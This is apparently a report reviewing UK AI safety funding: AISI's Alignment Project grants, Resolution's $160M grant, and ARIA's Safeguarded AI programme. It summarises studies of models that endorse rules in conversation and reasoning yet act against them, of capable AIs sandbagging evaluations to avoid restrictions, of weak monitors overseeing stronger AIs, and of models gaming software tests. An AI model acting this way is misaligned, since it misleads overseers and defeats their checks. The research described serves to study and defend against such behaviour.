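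AISI chose 20 projects. One of the scheme's objectives was to create methods that "ensure AI systems operate safely and predictably at scale", which is far more than a seed grant can achieve.

The Challenge Fund followed in March 2025 with a £5 million budget, enough for 25 grants of the maximum size. It covered four security problems, including the misuse of AI and attacks that get past a model's safeguards. These are easier to turn into deliverables than alignment is. A team can promise to attack a named safeguard 1,000 times and report how often it fails, and a developer can use the result immediately. The UK AI Security Institute also wanted evidence that the research would not happen without its money, and said it might use the results in its own tests of AI models.

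The Contracts Finder (2025) notice for the Challenge Fund gives a closing date of 1 August 2025, two days after the Alignment Project opened. AISI encouraged unsuccessful applicants to both earlier schemes to try the new one.

### The first round and its funders

The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, less than 8% of the total. According to the UK government, the winners were in eight countries.

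AISI rejected most applicants at the first stage. It had planned to announce its shortlist one week after the deadline. Each application could include up to 1,200 words across the three main statements, so 800 applications could have come to nearly a million words. If AISI kept to that timetable, its reviewers could not have thought very hard about whether each proposed deliverable was worth having. They could probably still tell which proposals were off topic, but a quick review is most likely to hurt unusual ideas from people outside the field. AISI gave unsuccessful applicants no individual feedback.

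By February 2026, when AISI announced the grants, new partners had increased the fund from just over £15 million to £27 million. That would be £450,000 per project if AISI split it equally among the 60 winners.

OpenAI's £5.6 million was about a fifth of the total and nearly half of the new money. The February announcements do not give amounts for the other backers, which include Anthropic and Microsoft as well as philanthropic and venture capital funders. Amazon Web Services, another backer, also provides computing resources. Mia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, said the field needs "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches".

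Grant holders' independence depends partly on what the companies funding the project may decide. Under the guidance, each funder could review and score applications by its own criteria. Funders could also have different expectations about publication, and AISI told applicants to clarify these before releasing any results. For-profit applicants might receive venture capital in return for equity, which could create commercial reasons for secrecy.

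An AI developer could in theory use these powers to favour research that suits its products, or to avoid paying for research that might embarrass it, but there is no evidence that any company did so. AISI says it considered conflicts of interest from the first stage. In describing the final selection, it mentions expert reviewers and a moderation board, but no separate scoring by companies. OpenAI and Microsoft also joined publicly only on the day AISI announced the winners. Still, applicants could not know a particular funder's criteria. Advisers can have interests too. Bengio founded LawZero and sits on the fund's advisory board, although the board's stated job is to guide the fund's direction and research focus, not to choose grants.

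Company backing could also help with adoption, since Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI are among the organisations that might use a successful method, but the guidance does not commit any of them to try one. A modest condition of joining, such as agreeing to test two of the funded methods on a current model, would have given some teams a way to move from level one to level two or three.

### The missing second round

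When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the government announced the winners in February, both said that a second round would open that summer, but it did not. By August, AISI had posted a notice on the fund's website saying that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to run further academic grant programmes. AISI gave no reason in the notice.

No new AISI grant call seems to have opened between then and early December. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the institute another £120 million, more than four times the size of the Alignment Project. The Treasury described this as money for testing, research and technical standards, but did not mention alignment grants. A two-year project that started in spring 2026 will end in spring 2028, and for now its team cannot count on a second grant from the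 same fund.

Several people behind the fund have also left. Irving announced that he was moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area "for family reasons" and would start an alignment non-profit while continuing to advise AISI. The non-profit, Resolution, launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent. Its founders include Jacob Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts from AISI's alignment team, which had run the Alignment Project, and more of the team's researchers were due to join. Others came from Timaeus, a group that applies a mathematical theory of learning to alignment. Neither Irving's announcement nor AISI's notice connects the departures with the missing round.

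The departures could still affect the 60 projects already under way. Those teams rely on AISI for their monthly calls and the final review, and a new sponsor may know less about why a team promised what it did.

In July, Resolution received a grant from Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the funder is providing $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power Resolution needs. The full amount is more than four times the first round of the Alignment Project, the fund Resolution's founders had left, and it goes to one organisation. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026).

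The published conditions are about Resolution's growth rather than its findings. Resolution says it will use the money to speed up progress or to find evidence of why alignment is hard, so a well-supported negative result would fulfil the grant's purpose. The grant decision took six weeks from the first conversation. AISI's timetable allowed eight to ten weeks between the application deadline and a decision, for grants mostly under £1 million.

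A private donor can move this quickly because it does not have to run an open competition or account to taxpayers for each payment. It also has to trust a small group of people. Irving and the other founders had long research records. An unknown team with a better idea would have had a fairer chance at AISI, provided someone read its 1,200-word application carefully.

Resolution also acknowledges that it may be competing with other new groups for a limited supply of experienced researchers. It does not plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring. It offers pay well above academic norms, which universities with Alignment Project grants may find hard to match. A small part of its grant is for funding alignment research elsewhere.

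## What the Alignment Project's grants have produced

By early December 2026, the Alignment Project's 60 teams had held their grants for less than ten months. Searches of the preprint server arXiv for the fund's name and for known grant holders turn up two papers that acknowledge its funding.

The true number is probably higher. Search tools often miss acknowledgements, which tend to sit in a footnote or after the conclusion. Some teams also get their money through one of the fund's partners and may thank only that partner. CIFAR, for example, is paying for four Canadian projects in the round (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). Plenty of good research also takes longer than ten months to write up.

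Counting every paper on a suitable topic would overstate the fund's output. Lechner and colleagues' theory of learning through debate fits AISI's agenda closely, but they acknowledge ARIA, Coefficient Giving and several Canadian funders. ARIA backs the Alignment Project but also runs its own programmes, so acknowledging ARIA is not enough to show that a paper came from the fund.

The two confirmed papers are a set of training experiments, with mostly discouraging results, and a work of economic theory.

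### Teaching values before teaching behaviour

Late in training, developers show a model examples of good behaviour, but the examples can't cover every situation it will meet. Developers rely on the model to draw the right lesson from them, and sometimes they fit more than one. If every example shows an honest answer being praised, the model might learn to be honest or to seek praise.

Alignment midtraining is one proposed remedy. Before the model sees any examples, the developer trains it on many documents describing the values it should have. These documents look like ordinary text, such as articles or memos, rather than chatbot conversations. The developer hopes the model will then interpret ambiguous examples as intended.

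AI companies have also studied this, with conflicting results. *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) cites work at Anthropic in which documents about a model's constitution, a written statement of its principles, improved its behaviour in situations missing from its training. It also cites a team at OpenAI that found the effects tended to disappear after the model was trained in reasoning.

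Five of the paper's six authors work at Arcadia Impact, a British non-profit, and the sixth is at Resolution. To keep out opinions that a model might have picked up elsewhere, they invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns trading crews to voyages. The clerk can have either of two motives. One is to follow a rule book called the Charter, under which each voyage goes to the qualified crew that has had the least work that year, with no mention of price. The other, called Coin, is to hire the cheapest crew. Suppose one qualified crew has had two jobs this year and wants 150 coins, and another has had nine jobs and wants 100. A clerk who follows the Charter hires the first crew.

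Training had three stages:

1. The model read 190 million tokens, or word fragments, of invented documents about clerks who follow the Charter, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text. A second copy read about clerks who maximise profit. A control copy read only ordinary text.
2. Each copy then had general training in following instructions.
3. Finally, each copy studied 8,192 sample assignments in which the Charter's choice was also the cheapest, so the samples fitted both motives.

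The team then tested the models on assignments where the two motives led to different crews, and found that the documents had determined which motive the models learned from the ambiguous examples. The largest model was GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The copy that had read about the Charter followed it 90% of the time, and the copy that had read about profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

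Next, Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the 8,192 samples, or 2%, with ones where the clerk chose a cheaper crew over the Charter's. The Charter-trained model now followed the Charter only 13% of the time. In the reverse experiment, a few pro-Charter samples cut how often the profit-trained model chose the cheapest crew from 92% to 46%. The team saw the same sensitivity in smaller models and with different amounts of midtraining.

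The collapse is understandable, because after the change "hire the cheapest" fitted all 8,192 samples and the Charter fitted only 98% of them. A system that learns by fitting examples would tend to switch to the rule that fits better. But midtraining also lost some of its effect when neither motive fitted every sample, in a mixture where 10% of samples favoured the Charter, 10% favoured profit and the rest fitted both. Real training data is likely to contain similar conflicts, because human raters sometimes reward the wrong answer.

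A developer would also struggle to notice the problem by talking to the model, so a safety case that relied on asking a model about its values would not detect it. The copy that now hired on price could still recall the Charter's clauses, and it endorsed the Charter in conversation about as often as the copy that followed it. The difference showed up only when the models had to assign crews, and it grew as the Charter's choice became more expensive.

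#### Rules without examples

The team also tested whether midtraining could teach rules that the later samples never demonstrated. This time every sample followed the Charter, but the samples demonstrated only five of its seven clauses. The other two appeared only in the midtraining documents. All the models learned the five demonstrated clauses, including the control, which had not been trained on documents about the Charter.

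For the two remaining clauses, midtraining on the documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's compliance from 19% to 53%, so the model still broke the rules nearly half the time. Midtraining also raised compliance from 26% to 37% in Gemma 3 27B, a smaller open model from Google.

Some of those documents contained worked examples of clerks applying the two clauses. When the team replaced these examples with general descriptions of clerks who obeyed the clauses, the gains shrank in both models. The version with general descriptions is closest to how midtraining would have to work in practice, since nobody can write worked examples for unforeseen situations.

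Results were worse in a second invented setting, a programming language called Python 4 in which every line ends with two semicolons and a statement can be true, false or "Perhaps". The team demonstrated four of its rules and covered four others only in the documents. As the models trained on the demonstrations, they followed the other four rules less often than before.

The method used in the final stage of training also matters. In another experiment, on Gemma 4 26B, the team replaced the sample assignments with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers and is rewarded for good ones. The effect of the Charter documents fell from 34% to 8% when the model had to answer without reasoning first. When it could reason, it sometimes quoted the Charter word for word but still hired the cheapest crew. Baines and colleagues could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules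 or was ignoring them.

#### How far the result goes

The team ran most versions of the experiment only once because each run was expensive. This makes smaller differences, such as the one between 26% and 37%, less reliable than a drop from 90% to 13%. The voyages are also simpler than the work companies want AI agents to do. The general instruction training was deliberately light, with about a tenth of the tokens in the full public recipe it came from and no training on human feedback.

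Baines and colleagues, who copied published methods, also expect that AI companies have better ones. A company could therefore reasonably reply that its own midtraining works, but it would have to publish the evidence to convince anyone else, which is more or less what the researchers ask companies to do.

This work is at level two of the four-level scale. The model was realistic, it could fail the tasks, and there was a control. The work gives developers a reason to trust an existing method less, though it doesn't offer a new one. Buck Shlegeris, who advises the fund, wants research to show how severe the risks are as well as reduce them, and by that standard the work is a success. It may also be more useful than a modest improvement to a technique no company uses.

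### When evaluations can screen out misaligned models

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026), a preliminary draft from September, comes from one of the three projects that AISI highlighted when it announced the grants. The paper applies the reasoning behind auctions to AI systems. An auctioneer can get a good price without understanding a bidder's brain, because the rules of the auction give bidders reasons to act on what the item is worth to them.

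They consider a designer who does not know what an AI system wants, what it can do or what it knows. The two sides interact in a fixed order:

1. The AI knows its own goals and abilities. The designer has only a set of probabilities.
2. The AI makes a report about itself, which could be its performance on an evaluation.
3. The designer's mechanism responds with instructions. It also sets a reward for each possible action, depending on the report. An infinitely bad reward amounts to a ban.
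4. The AI learns something about the situation that the designer cannot see, and then it acts.

The main assumption is that an AI can deliberately fail a test it is able to pass, which researchers call sandbagging, but cannot pass a test that is beyond its ability.

From this they prove a version of the revelation principle, a standard result in economics. Whatever a designer can achieve with a complicated mechanism, a simpler one can also achieve, in which the AI has no reason to lie about itself or to disobey. The simpler mechanism must also leave the AI no reason to do both together, since an AI that gains nothing by lying alone or disobeying alone might still gain by combining them.

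#### The two cases

To get definite answers about sandbagging, Bergemann and colleagues reduce the AI's task to choosing a number. Let *θ* be the best choice in the circumstances, *a* the AI's actual choice and *b* its bias. The designer's payoff is −(*a* − *θ*)², so doubling the error quadruples the loss. The AI's payoff is −(*a* − *θ* − *b*)², which is highest when *a* = *θ* + *b*.

Suppose a shop lets an AI system order its stock, and only the AI has the information to work out how many boxes the shop needs. The AI is biased and always orders 10 too many. The shop's loss is the square of the error, so if it needs 70 boxes and the AI orders 80, the loss is 10², or 100 points. Limiting orders to 75 boxes would reduce that loss to 25. But on a day when the shop needed 90 boxes, the limit would lead to a loss of 225 points, compared with 100 without it. A limit is therefore worth having only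 if the bias is large enough.

Now suppose the shop might have a weak model, which can handle orders of up to 80 boxes, or a capable one, which can handle up to 100. The shop can test the model before setting a limit.

Bergemann and colleagues show that when capable models are less biased, the test lets the designer do as well as if it had known each model's ability and bias from the start. The shop prefers to leave a capable model alone and limit a weak one to, say, 60 boxes. The capable model does its best on the test because it benefits from the freedom. The weak model would benefit too, but it cannot pass.

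If capable models are more biased, the test is useless. The shop would now want to limit the capable model to 60 boxes and leave the weak one free to order its maximum of 80. But a capable model can deliberately fail the test to look weak, then order 80. The best the designer can do is set the same limits for every model.

AI companies tie a model's release to its evaluations. A company that imposes extra restrictions on models with dangerous abilities in effect rewards a model for hiding those abilities. The theorem shows that no better scheme of limits would solve this problem if the most capable models are also the most biased.

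Nobody knows whether bias grows with ability, and the answer matters a great deal to the plan to align models by testing and correcting them. If bias does grow, evaluations stop being informative at about the point where developers most need them.

#### Using a weaker AI as a supervisor

Bergemann and colleagues also study a case of scalable oversight in which a weak and possibly biased monitor supervises a stronger AI. The monitor does not know the right answer, but it can see how biased the stronger AI is, for example by reading its reasoning. They construct a menu of reward schedules for the monitor to choose from. Whatever its own bias, the monitor does best by choosing a schedule that leads the stronger AI to do what the human wants.

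The result is striking because the human does not need to know either system's bias. But the monitor must identify the stronger system's bias correctly. In the midtraining experiments, a model's written reasoning quoted the Charter shortly before the model disregarded it. A monitor that trusted those quotations would have concluded that the model was following the rules.

#### What the model leaves out

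The sandbagging theorem covers cases where you can infer a model's bias from its ability. In reality, two equally capable models could have quite different goals, and a test of ability would not distinguish between them.

The assumption that nobody can fake an ability is also too strong, because a model trained on the test questions can look more capable than it is. The shop would then give a weak, biased model the freedom it meant for a capable one.

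The approach also treats an AI as having stable preferences. Bergemann and colleagues defend this partly as a convenient way to describe consistent behaviour, and they expect commercial pressure to make AI systems more consistent. The assumption can fail, or at least a model may not act on the preferences it expresses, as with the model that endorsed the Charter and then hired on price.

Some of the other results need even stronger assumptions. In one, several AI systems report on each other, and the designer can bring about any outcome it likes. This works because a reward to an AI is only a number, so the designer can make it as large as necessary. The result also requires the systems to have sufficiently different beliefs about one another. The economists present it as a benchmark and say that current systems might not have such sophisticated beliefs at all.

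The sandbagging paper calls its setting "certainly oversimplified" and expresses hope that it will lead to more serious empirical work. For now the paper is at level one, like the "Sensitive Debate" protocol. Researchers could move the result up a level by training some models to have a hidden bias, offering looser permissions to those that score badly on a test, and seeing whether the capable ones start to fail.

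The paper presents the kind of framework AISI had said to expect. But none of its five worked examples covers users' changing preferences or an AI system's memory, the two specific subjects in AISI's announcement. The team still has time to study them, and changing course is normal in research.

### The other highlighted projects

The Stanford project on optimisers does not seem to have produced a paper that acknowledges the grant yet, but a paper from just before the award shows where the team started.

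Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam posted *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* (2026) in the weeks before AISI announced the grants, and they credit other funders. They wanted to know why Energy Conserving Descent, an optimiser Silverstein helped develop, did well on scientific problems but badly on transformers.

The researchers explain the method with an analogy from physics. A standard optimiser behaves like a ball rolling downhill with friction, which comes to rest in a valley, where the model makes few errors. In Energy Conserving Descent there is no friction. Instead, the ball gets heavier as the errors decrease, so it slows down near good solutions.

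Transformers contain groups of parameters that can rotate together without changing the model's answers. A training method that works like a ball rolling downhill with a fixed amount of energy can waste some of that energy on these rotations, which leaves less for the descent. The parameters involved are only about 0.5% of the total in the model studied, but they are in the attention heads, which determine which earlier words matter to the next one. The remedy was to add random values that training does not adjust, so that rotating the parameters changes the answers.

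With this change, Energy Conserving Descent roughly matched SOAP, a leading optimiser that needs more memory, on a model with 124 million parameters. That is about the size of the smallest GPT-2, from 2019, and nearly 900 times smaller than the largest model in the midtraining experiments. Silverstein and colleagues leave larger models to future work.

So AISI was paying partly to scale up an idea that already had good results on a small model. That made it a fairly safe bet as far as training speed is concerned. Whether the method would also let developers steer training towards aligned models is much less certain, and the mathematics suggests why. If the ball moves chaotically enough for long enough, the chance of ending up at a particular setting of the parameters, written *Θ*, follows

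*p*(*Θ*) ∝ (*F*(*Θ*) − *F*₀)<sup>−*ηd*/2</sup>

Here *F* is the model's error, *F*₀ is a guess at the lowest achievable error, *d* is the number of parameters, and *η* controls how strongly the optimiser favours low error. This is the known probability distribution that AISI mentioned in its announcement.

This formula considers only a solution's error. If an aligned model and a misaligned one do equally well on the training data, which is the case that worries alignment researchers, the formula gives any single version of either the same probability. The kind with more versions is therefore more likely to emerge, and if misaligned solutions are simpler, there may well be more of them. Predicting which kind will emerge would be useful, but the team would need another method to change the outcome.

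The paper is at level one, and none of the credit for it belongs to the grant.

Neither of the two confirmed papers comes from the third highlighted project, LawZero's Scientist AI. AISI says LawZero will train the component that checks hypotheses "to minimise agency", so that it has less incentive to deceive anyone or pursue its own goals. AISI also expects the system for tracking where web data came from to help the model tell facts from opinions and avoid copying bad behaviour in human writing.

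A prototype would show that LawZero can build these parts. Reaching level two would require comparing the prototype with an ordinarily trained model of similar size, on tasks where deception would be advantageous. The grant supports some of LawZero's work on a whole system, so outsiders trying to judge the grant will find it hard to identify which results it funded unless LawZero tells them.

### Projects with results still to come

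Other grant holders have publicly described their plans, some of which would be easy to check. The ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, Germany, has a two-year grant that pays for five full-time researchers to study test awareness, a model's ability to tell when it is being tested. If a model behaves well only when it notices a test, most safety evaluations won't show how it behaves the rest of the time.

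The institute promises to release benchmarks, methods for detecting test awareness inside a model, recipes for training models that have it, and software for reducing it. Anyone will be able to check in 2028 whether these exist. They would also help with the sandbagging experiment, since a model has to recognise a test before it can deliberately fail it. No paper crediting the grant seems to have appeared yet.

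The four Canadian teams have less time. CIFAR is giving each of them C$165,000 for one year, with a possible extension for a second. According to Brooks, their aims are quite varied:

- Zhijing Jin of the University of Toronto wants to use game theory to give provable guarantees about groups of AI agents that work together.
- Linglong Kong of the University of Alberta will study whether corrective training can be a trustworthy safety mechanism or whether more fundamental safeguards are necessary.
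- Yonatan Kahn, also at Toronto, will generate data from simulated physics experiments, so that researchers know the true structure of the data and can check whether a model has learned it.
- Bei Jiang, also at Alberta, will adapt statistical tools for rare events to estimate how often language models fail.

Kong's question suits a public grant because either answer would be useful. The midtraining results already suggest that a small amount of later training can undo earlier work, and it would help to know how much correction is needed to restore that work.

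Jiang's project addresses a problem for any safety case. If a model does something dangerous once in a million uses, a developer that tests it 10,000 times has about a 1% chance of seeing this happen. To be 95% confident by ordinary testing that the rate is below one in a million, the developer would need about three million tests without a failure. Better statistics could reduce that number, but only by making assumptions about how failures arise. A method would reach level two if it worked on a current model and its estimates were checked against a very large number of real tests.

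Jin proposes a guarantee about several AI agents, which is a lot to attempt with a one-year grant. The theory by Bergemann and colleagues gives some idea of how many assumptions such a guarantee might need.

### AISI's own reporting

Grant holders have to send AISI regular milestone reports to get paid, so AISI must know far more about their progress than outsiders do. It has not published those reports on the Alignment Project's website, which describes the fund and its backers but lists no research results. AISI's general grants page has no reports from grant holders either. That page also covers the 20 projects in the earlier Systemic Safety Grants and describes them as still in progress.

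Most final reports are not due yet. The shortest projects could have finished by the autumn, but the two-year ones have until 2028. AISI could publish each team's milestones now, because it agreed on them with the teams at the start. Unless it does, a team that quietly abandons a difficult experiment and writes an easier paper will look as successful as one that did what it promised.

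## ARIA's Safeguarded AI: a planned product that changed

ARIA, the British research agency that also backs the Alignment Project, published dated milestones for its Safeguarded AI programme before it had chosen all the teams, and later dropped or changed much of the plan. Because the milestones were published, outsiders can compare them with what happened, which they cannot yet do for AISI's grants.

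The Safeguarded AI programme has a budget of £59 million. It started in mid-2024 and is due to end in December 2027. David Dalrymple, the software engineer who first directed it, wanted a way to use very capable AI systems without having to trust them.

### The original design

Developers usually test a model on sample questions, or ask skilled people to try to make it misbehave. Even if they find no problems, a user may still make a request that nobody tried and cause the model to misbehave. In the thesis that launched the programme, ARIA proposed a stronger standard, a mathematical proof that covers every starting situation the engineers consider plausible.

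Balancing an electricity grid was one of the suggested uses. Supply has to match demand from second to second, which gets harder as the grid takes on more wind farms, rooftop solar panels and batteries. Suppose a grid operator wants an AI controller to do the balancing. Under the 2024 plan, the work would go like this:

1. **Model.** Engineers and AI assistants write a mathematical model of the grid, including the weather, the demand and the ways equipment can fail. People review every change to it, as programmers review code.
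2. **Specification.** The operator and others with a stake in the grid agree on a precise definition of "unsafe" and on how small the chance of it must be.
3. **Solution and proof.** A powerful AI system, locked inside a secure facility, trains a controller and searches for a proof that it meets the specification.
4. **Check.** A small program checks the proof. If the proof fails, the program returns an error, or a situation in which the controller breaks the rules, and the AI tries again.
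5. **Use.** Only a controller with a valid proof leaves the facility. Staff then watch whether the real grid still behaves like the model.

ARIA called this safeguard a **gatekeeper**, because it lets through only what the AI has proved. It relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find, just as a sudoku is easier to check than to solve. A sound checker will reject a false proof even if the AI that wrote it is unreliable or hostile. The debate safety case also keeps its agent in a sealed datacentre, but it depends on training the agent to be honest, whereas the gatekeeper depends on people getting the model, the specification and the checker right.

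Writing the specification is harder than it sounds. In ARIA's example, the AI must have less than a one in 10,000 chance of harming somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing:

*P*(harm with the AI, and no harm if it does nothing) < 10<sup>−4</sup>

For a grid, someone has to decide what period this covers. If it is one day, and the days are independent, the chance of at least one such harm over ten years could be as high as 31%. Someone also has to define "doing nothing". A grid that nobody balances would soon collapse and harm many people, so even a terrible AI controller could pass. The comparison only makes sense if "doing nothing" means leaving the existing controls in charge.

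The thesis also included a fallback for controllers that are too complicated to prove safe in advance. A fast checker would run alongside the controller and approve an action only if a simple backup could still bring the grid to a safe state afterwards. If the checker could not confirm this in time, the backup would take over. The backup would only have to keep the grid safe, and running the grid this way might be expensive.

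Dalrymple's largest hope was that successful demonstrations might lead governments and companies to agree to use the most powerful AI only inside systems like this. ARIA thought such an agreement could become rational if people believed that the approach could make it safe to release superhuman AI agents within 15 years, and that it would meanwhile deliver more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI.

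### The budget and the promised results

ARIA divided the programme into three technical areas, each responding to a common doubt. The tools were meant to show that people could write down what "safe" means in the real world, the machine-learning work that a provably safe system could compete with an ordinary one, and the applications that people would use such a system.

| Area | Money announced | Who would do the work | Promised results |
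|---|---|---|---|
| Tools: theory | Part of the £8.6 million left over from the other calls | 22 projects | A definition of a common language for models, specifications and proofs |
| Tools: software | £14.2 million | 3–6 teams | A platform for storing models and checking proofs, and interfaces for inspecting them |
| Tools: social questions | £3.4 million | Academic groups | Ways for the people affected to agree on acceptable risks |
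| Machine learning | £1 million, then £18 million | Up to five teams to write proposals, then one organisation | AI that helps write models, verifies safety and trains controllers |
| Applications | £5.4 million, then £8.4 million | About ten pilots, then 2–4 full teams | Test problems and requirements, then products |

The software figure comes from Innovate UK Business Connect's listing of the funding call, *ARIA* (2025), and the budget for the social questions comes from ARIA (2024). The other figures come from ARIA's calls for the other areas.

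The application pilots had unusually concrete deliverables. According to ARIA, each product team had to write test problems ranging from simple to hard, find data or simulators, design ways to measure a controller's performance, and work out a believable route to real use. Each quarter, ARIA met the teams and asked for a light report on progress and costs. The most ambitious goal was for an operator to be using one of the products in its everyday work by 2028. ARIA chose nine teams, including two led from Oxford, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

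The machine-learning award came with the most conditions. An AI that can satisfy any specification could also satisfy a harmful one, so ARIA would give the £18 million only to a British non-profit with strong security and a board committed to the public interest. Applicants also had to secure pledges of at least £3.6 million from other funders. ARIA warned that it might "choose to fund zero teams".

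Under the schedule in the same calls, ARIA would narrow the applications to between two and four in July 2026. The theory teams would hand over the full definition of their language that September, and the software teams would finish building it a year later. The application teams would deliver products or real pilots by the end of 2027. The schedule depended on the machine-learning organisation because it would approve the software requirements and maintain the code afterwards.

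By then, ARIA had already loosened its promise of proof. In a later revision of the thesis, ARIA said it would also accept estimates of risk "with merely asymptotic correctness guarantees" if they came with adversarial training. Such an estimate is certain to approach the right answer only as computing power grows without limit, so it could still be wrong on a real computer.

### The end of the machine-learning award

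Full applications for the £18 million were due on 1 October 2025, but ARIA never made the award. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, published on 28 November 2025, Dalrymple said each of the last four or five frontier models had been more capable than he expected. Measurements by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, showed the same trend. He now thought general-purpose models would soon have many of the skills the new organisation was supposed to develop, whether or not ARIA paid for them.

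By Dalrymple's account, the decision was quick. He told colleagues that ARIA would probably end up choosing nobody, and the chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple and the chief executive agreed.

ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools. Dalrymple argued that AI companies are always looking for hard tasks to train their next models on, and that free software for writing and checking proofs would provide such tasks. A model can game software tests by writing code that passes only those tests, but a proof checker is much harder to game because the proof must show that the code is correct in every case.

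Dalrymple's forecast has held up well for finding proofs. ARIA cites a 2025 benchmark in which off-the-shelf models had to turn 12,504 specifications into programs with proofs of correctness. The models succeeded on 82% in Dafny, a programming language designed for this kind of work, but on only 27% in Lean, which mathematicians also use. In SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, describes how a team later used general-purpose AI to translate zlib, a very common compression library, into Lean. The team also proved that compressing and then decompressing a file always gives back the original.

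The forecast is less convincing for the rest of the machine-learning work. The benchmark gave the models finished specifications, so it did not test whether AI can help engineers describe a power grid accurately, which was another of the award's aims. Better commercial models also do not create the secure non-profit that ARIA had considered necessary.

### From power grids to cybersecurity

ARIA then changed the applications. It said the existing pilots would run to their planned end and a few might be extended, but there would be no second phase for physical systems such as grids. Its reason was that progress in AI had disproved "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available".

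This assumption mattered because the original plan was to release the benefits of powerful AI more safely by containing the dangerous model and releasing only the products it had proved safe. A gatekeeper around one model gives no protection from the others if anyone can use a similar model directly. ARIA decided to help society withstand attacks by such models, starting with cyberattacks.

When ARIA invited proposals for applications in August 2024, it left out verified software because the AI community already considered it possible and valuable, and ARIA's mission is to change what people think is possible. In May 2026 it reversed that decision and offered £20 million for verified software. By November it was backing eight projects with £22 million, on subjects ranging from the containment of AI agents to code used on millions of Android devices.

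Ammann justifies the change by arguing that AI can now find security flaws faster than people can fix them. A proof can rule out a whole class of flaws at once. HACMS, an earlier programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, showed that this works. Expert attackers failed to break its verified flight-control software, including on a manned helicopter. The obstacle was the labour required. Verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or fewer than 350 lines per person per year. ARIA wants to find out how far AI can raise that rate.

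The cybersecurity projects have much tighter checks than the Alignment Project's grants. ARIA planned to run them in eight-week cycles. A team spends six weeks building a component and proving it secure, an independent team spends a week attacking it, and everyone spends the last week reviewing the results and choosing the next target. ARIA pays the attackers under a service contract, and the builders must publish their specifications and proofs. At AISI, by contrast, the fund's own staff judge the final reports.

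ARIA still gives the programme's total as £59 million, but the calls for software and social questions, the £18 million added to the tools, the application pilots and the cybersecurity projects add up to £63 million, not counting any theory. Some awards may have been smaller than planned, or some of the £18 million may have gone to cybersecurity instead. ARIA does not seem to have published a breakdown.

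### The 2024 and 2026 theses compared

ARIA replaced the thesis in May 2026 under Ammann, by which time Dalrymple had become a technical adviser. ARIA also renumbered the areas, so "Technical Area 2" means machine learning in documents from 2025 and applications in those from 2026.

| Target | Status in May 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| A common language for models, specifications and proofs | Kept | Little; it must still cover both physical systems and software |
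| Software for storing models and checking proofs | Kept and expanded | ARIA now wants it to serve large numbers of AI agents working in parallel |
| Interfaces for inspecting models and monitoring systems | Kept | They must also help people follow research done by AI agents |
| Ways to agree on acceptable risks | Kept | ARIA added questions about privacy and who should govern the tools |
| A secure non-profit to develop specialised AI | Dropped | General-purpose models are to do the work |
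| A product in use in a physical setting such as a grid | Postponed | ARIA may return to it as the tools improve |
| International agreement to use powerful AI only behind gatekeepers | Dropped | ARIA considers it unlikely to come in time |
| Verified software and hardware that can survive attack | New | Cybersecurity comes first |

The tools therefore changed little, but nearly everything that was supposed to use them did. Some of the schedule no longer makes sense. The organisation that was going to maintain the software will not exist, and ARIA lists long-term maintenance as an open question.

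Success has also become harder to check. In 2024 ARIA promised a system that would beat existing operations on both performance and robustness in at least one field, which an outsider could have tested. In 2026 it promises "credible proof points" by the end of the programme and says other people will probably build the most important applications later. That may well be true of good infrastructure, but nobody will be able to confirm it in December 2027.

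The programme's assumptions about alignment have also changed, though less obviously. The 2024 design was supposed to work even if the AI inside the secure facility was dangerous. The new thesis still does not require anyone to trust the AI blindly, but ARIA says the benefit it can get from AI agents depends on how aligned and reliable they are. It is monitoring whether alignment methods keep working as models improve, and whether it should assume that frontier models will stay "reasonably steerable through 2030". The programme now partly depends on the kind of research the Alignment Project funds.

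### Theory, software and pilots so far

The 22 theory projects were supposed to produce one joint document, a dissertation-length definition of the languages, by September 2026. That month, ARIA's *Funded projects* still described the document as the "intended output", although at least seven of the projects had closed. ARIA does not seem to have published the document since.

Individual theorists have produced papers. In April 2026, Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, who each lead one of the projects, posted one on combining proofs of stability. ARIA lists it as further reading for the new thesis. Engineers often prove that a system is stable by finding a Lyapunov function, a number that measures how far the system is from its target and always falls over time. Finding one for a whole national grid may be hopeless, so it would help to prove properties of each region and then combine the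 results.

A toy grid with two regions shows why the joining is difficult. Let *x* and *y* be the amounts by which the frequency in each region is off target, and suppose that at every step

*x*<sub>new</sub> = 0.5*x* + 0.2*y*  and  *y*<sub>new</sub> = 0.5*y* + 0.2*x*

The engineers in the first region assume that neither error is currently larger than some amount *m*. Their own error at the next step is then at most 0.5*m* + 0.2*m*, or 0.7*m*. The same bound holds for the second region, so the larger of the two errors shrinks by at least 30% every step and serves as a Lyapunov function for the whole grid. If 0.2 is replaced with 0.6, each region is still stable on its own, but if both start with the same error, it grows by 10% a step. Combining proofs about the parts into a proof about the whole is called assume-guarantee reasoning, and a useful theory has to establish when it works.

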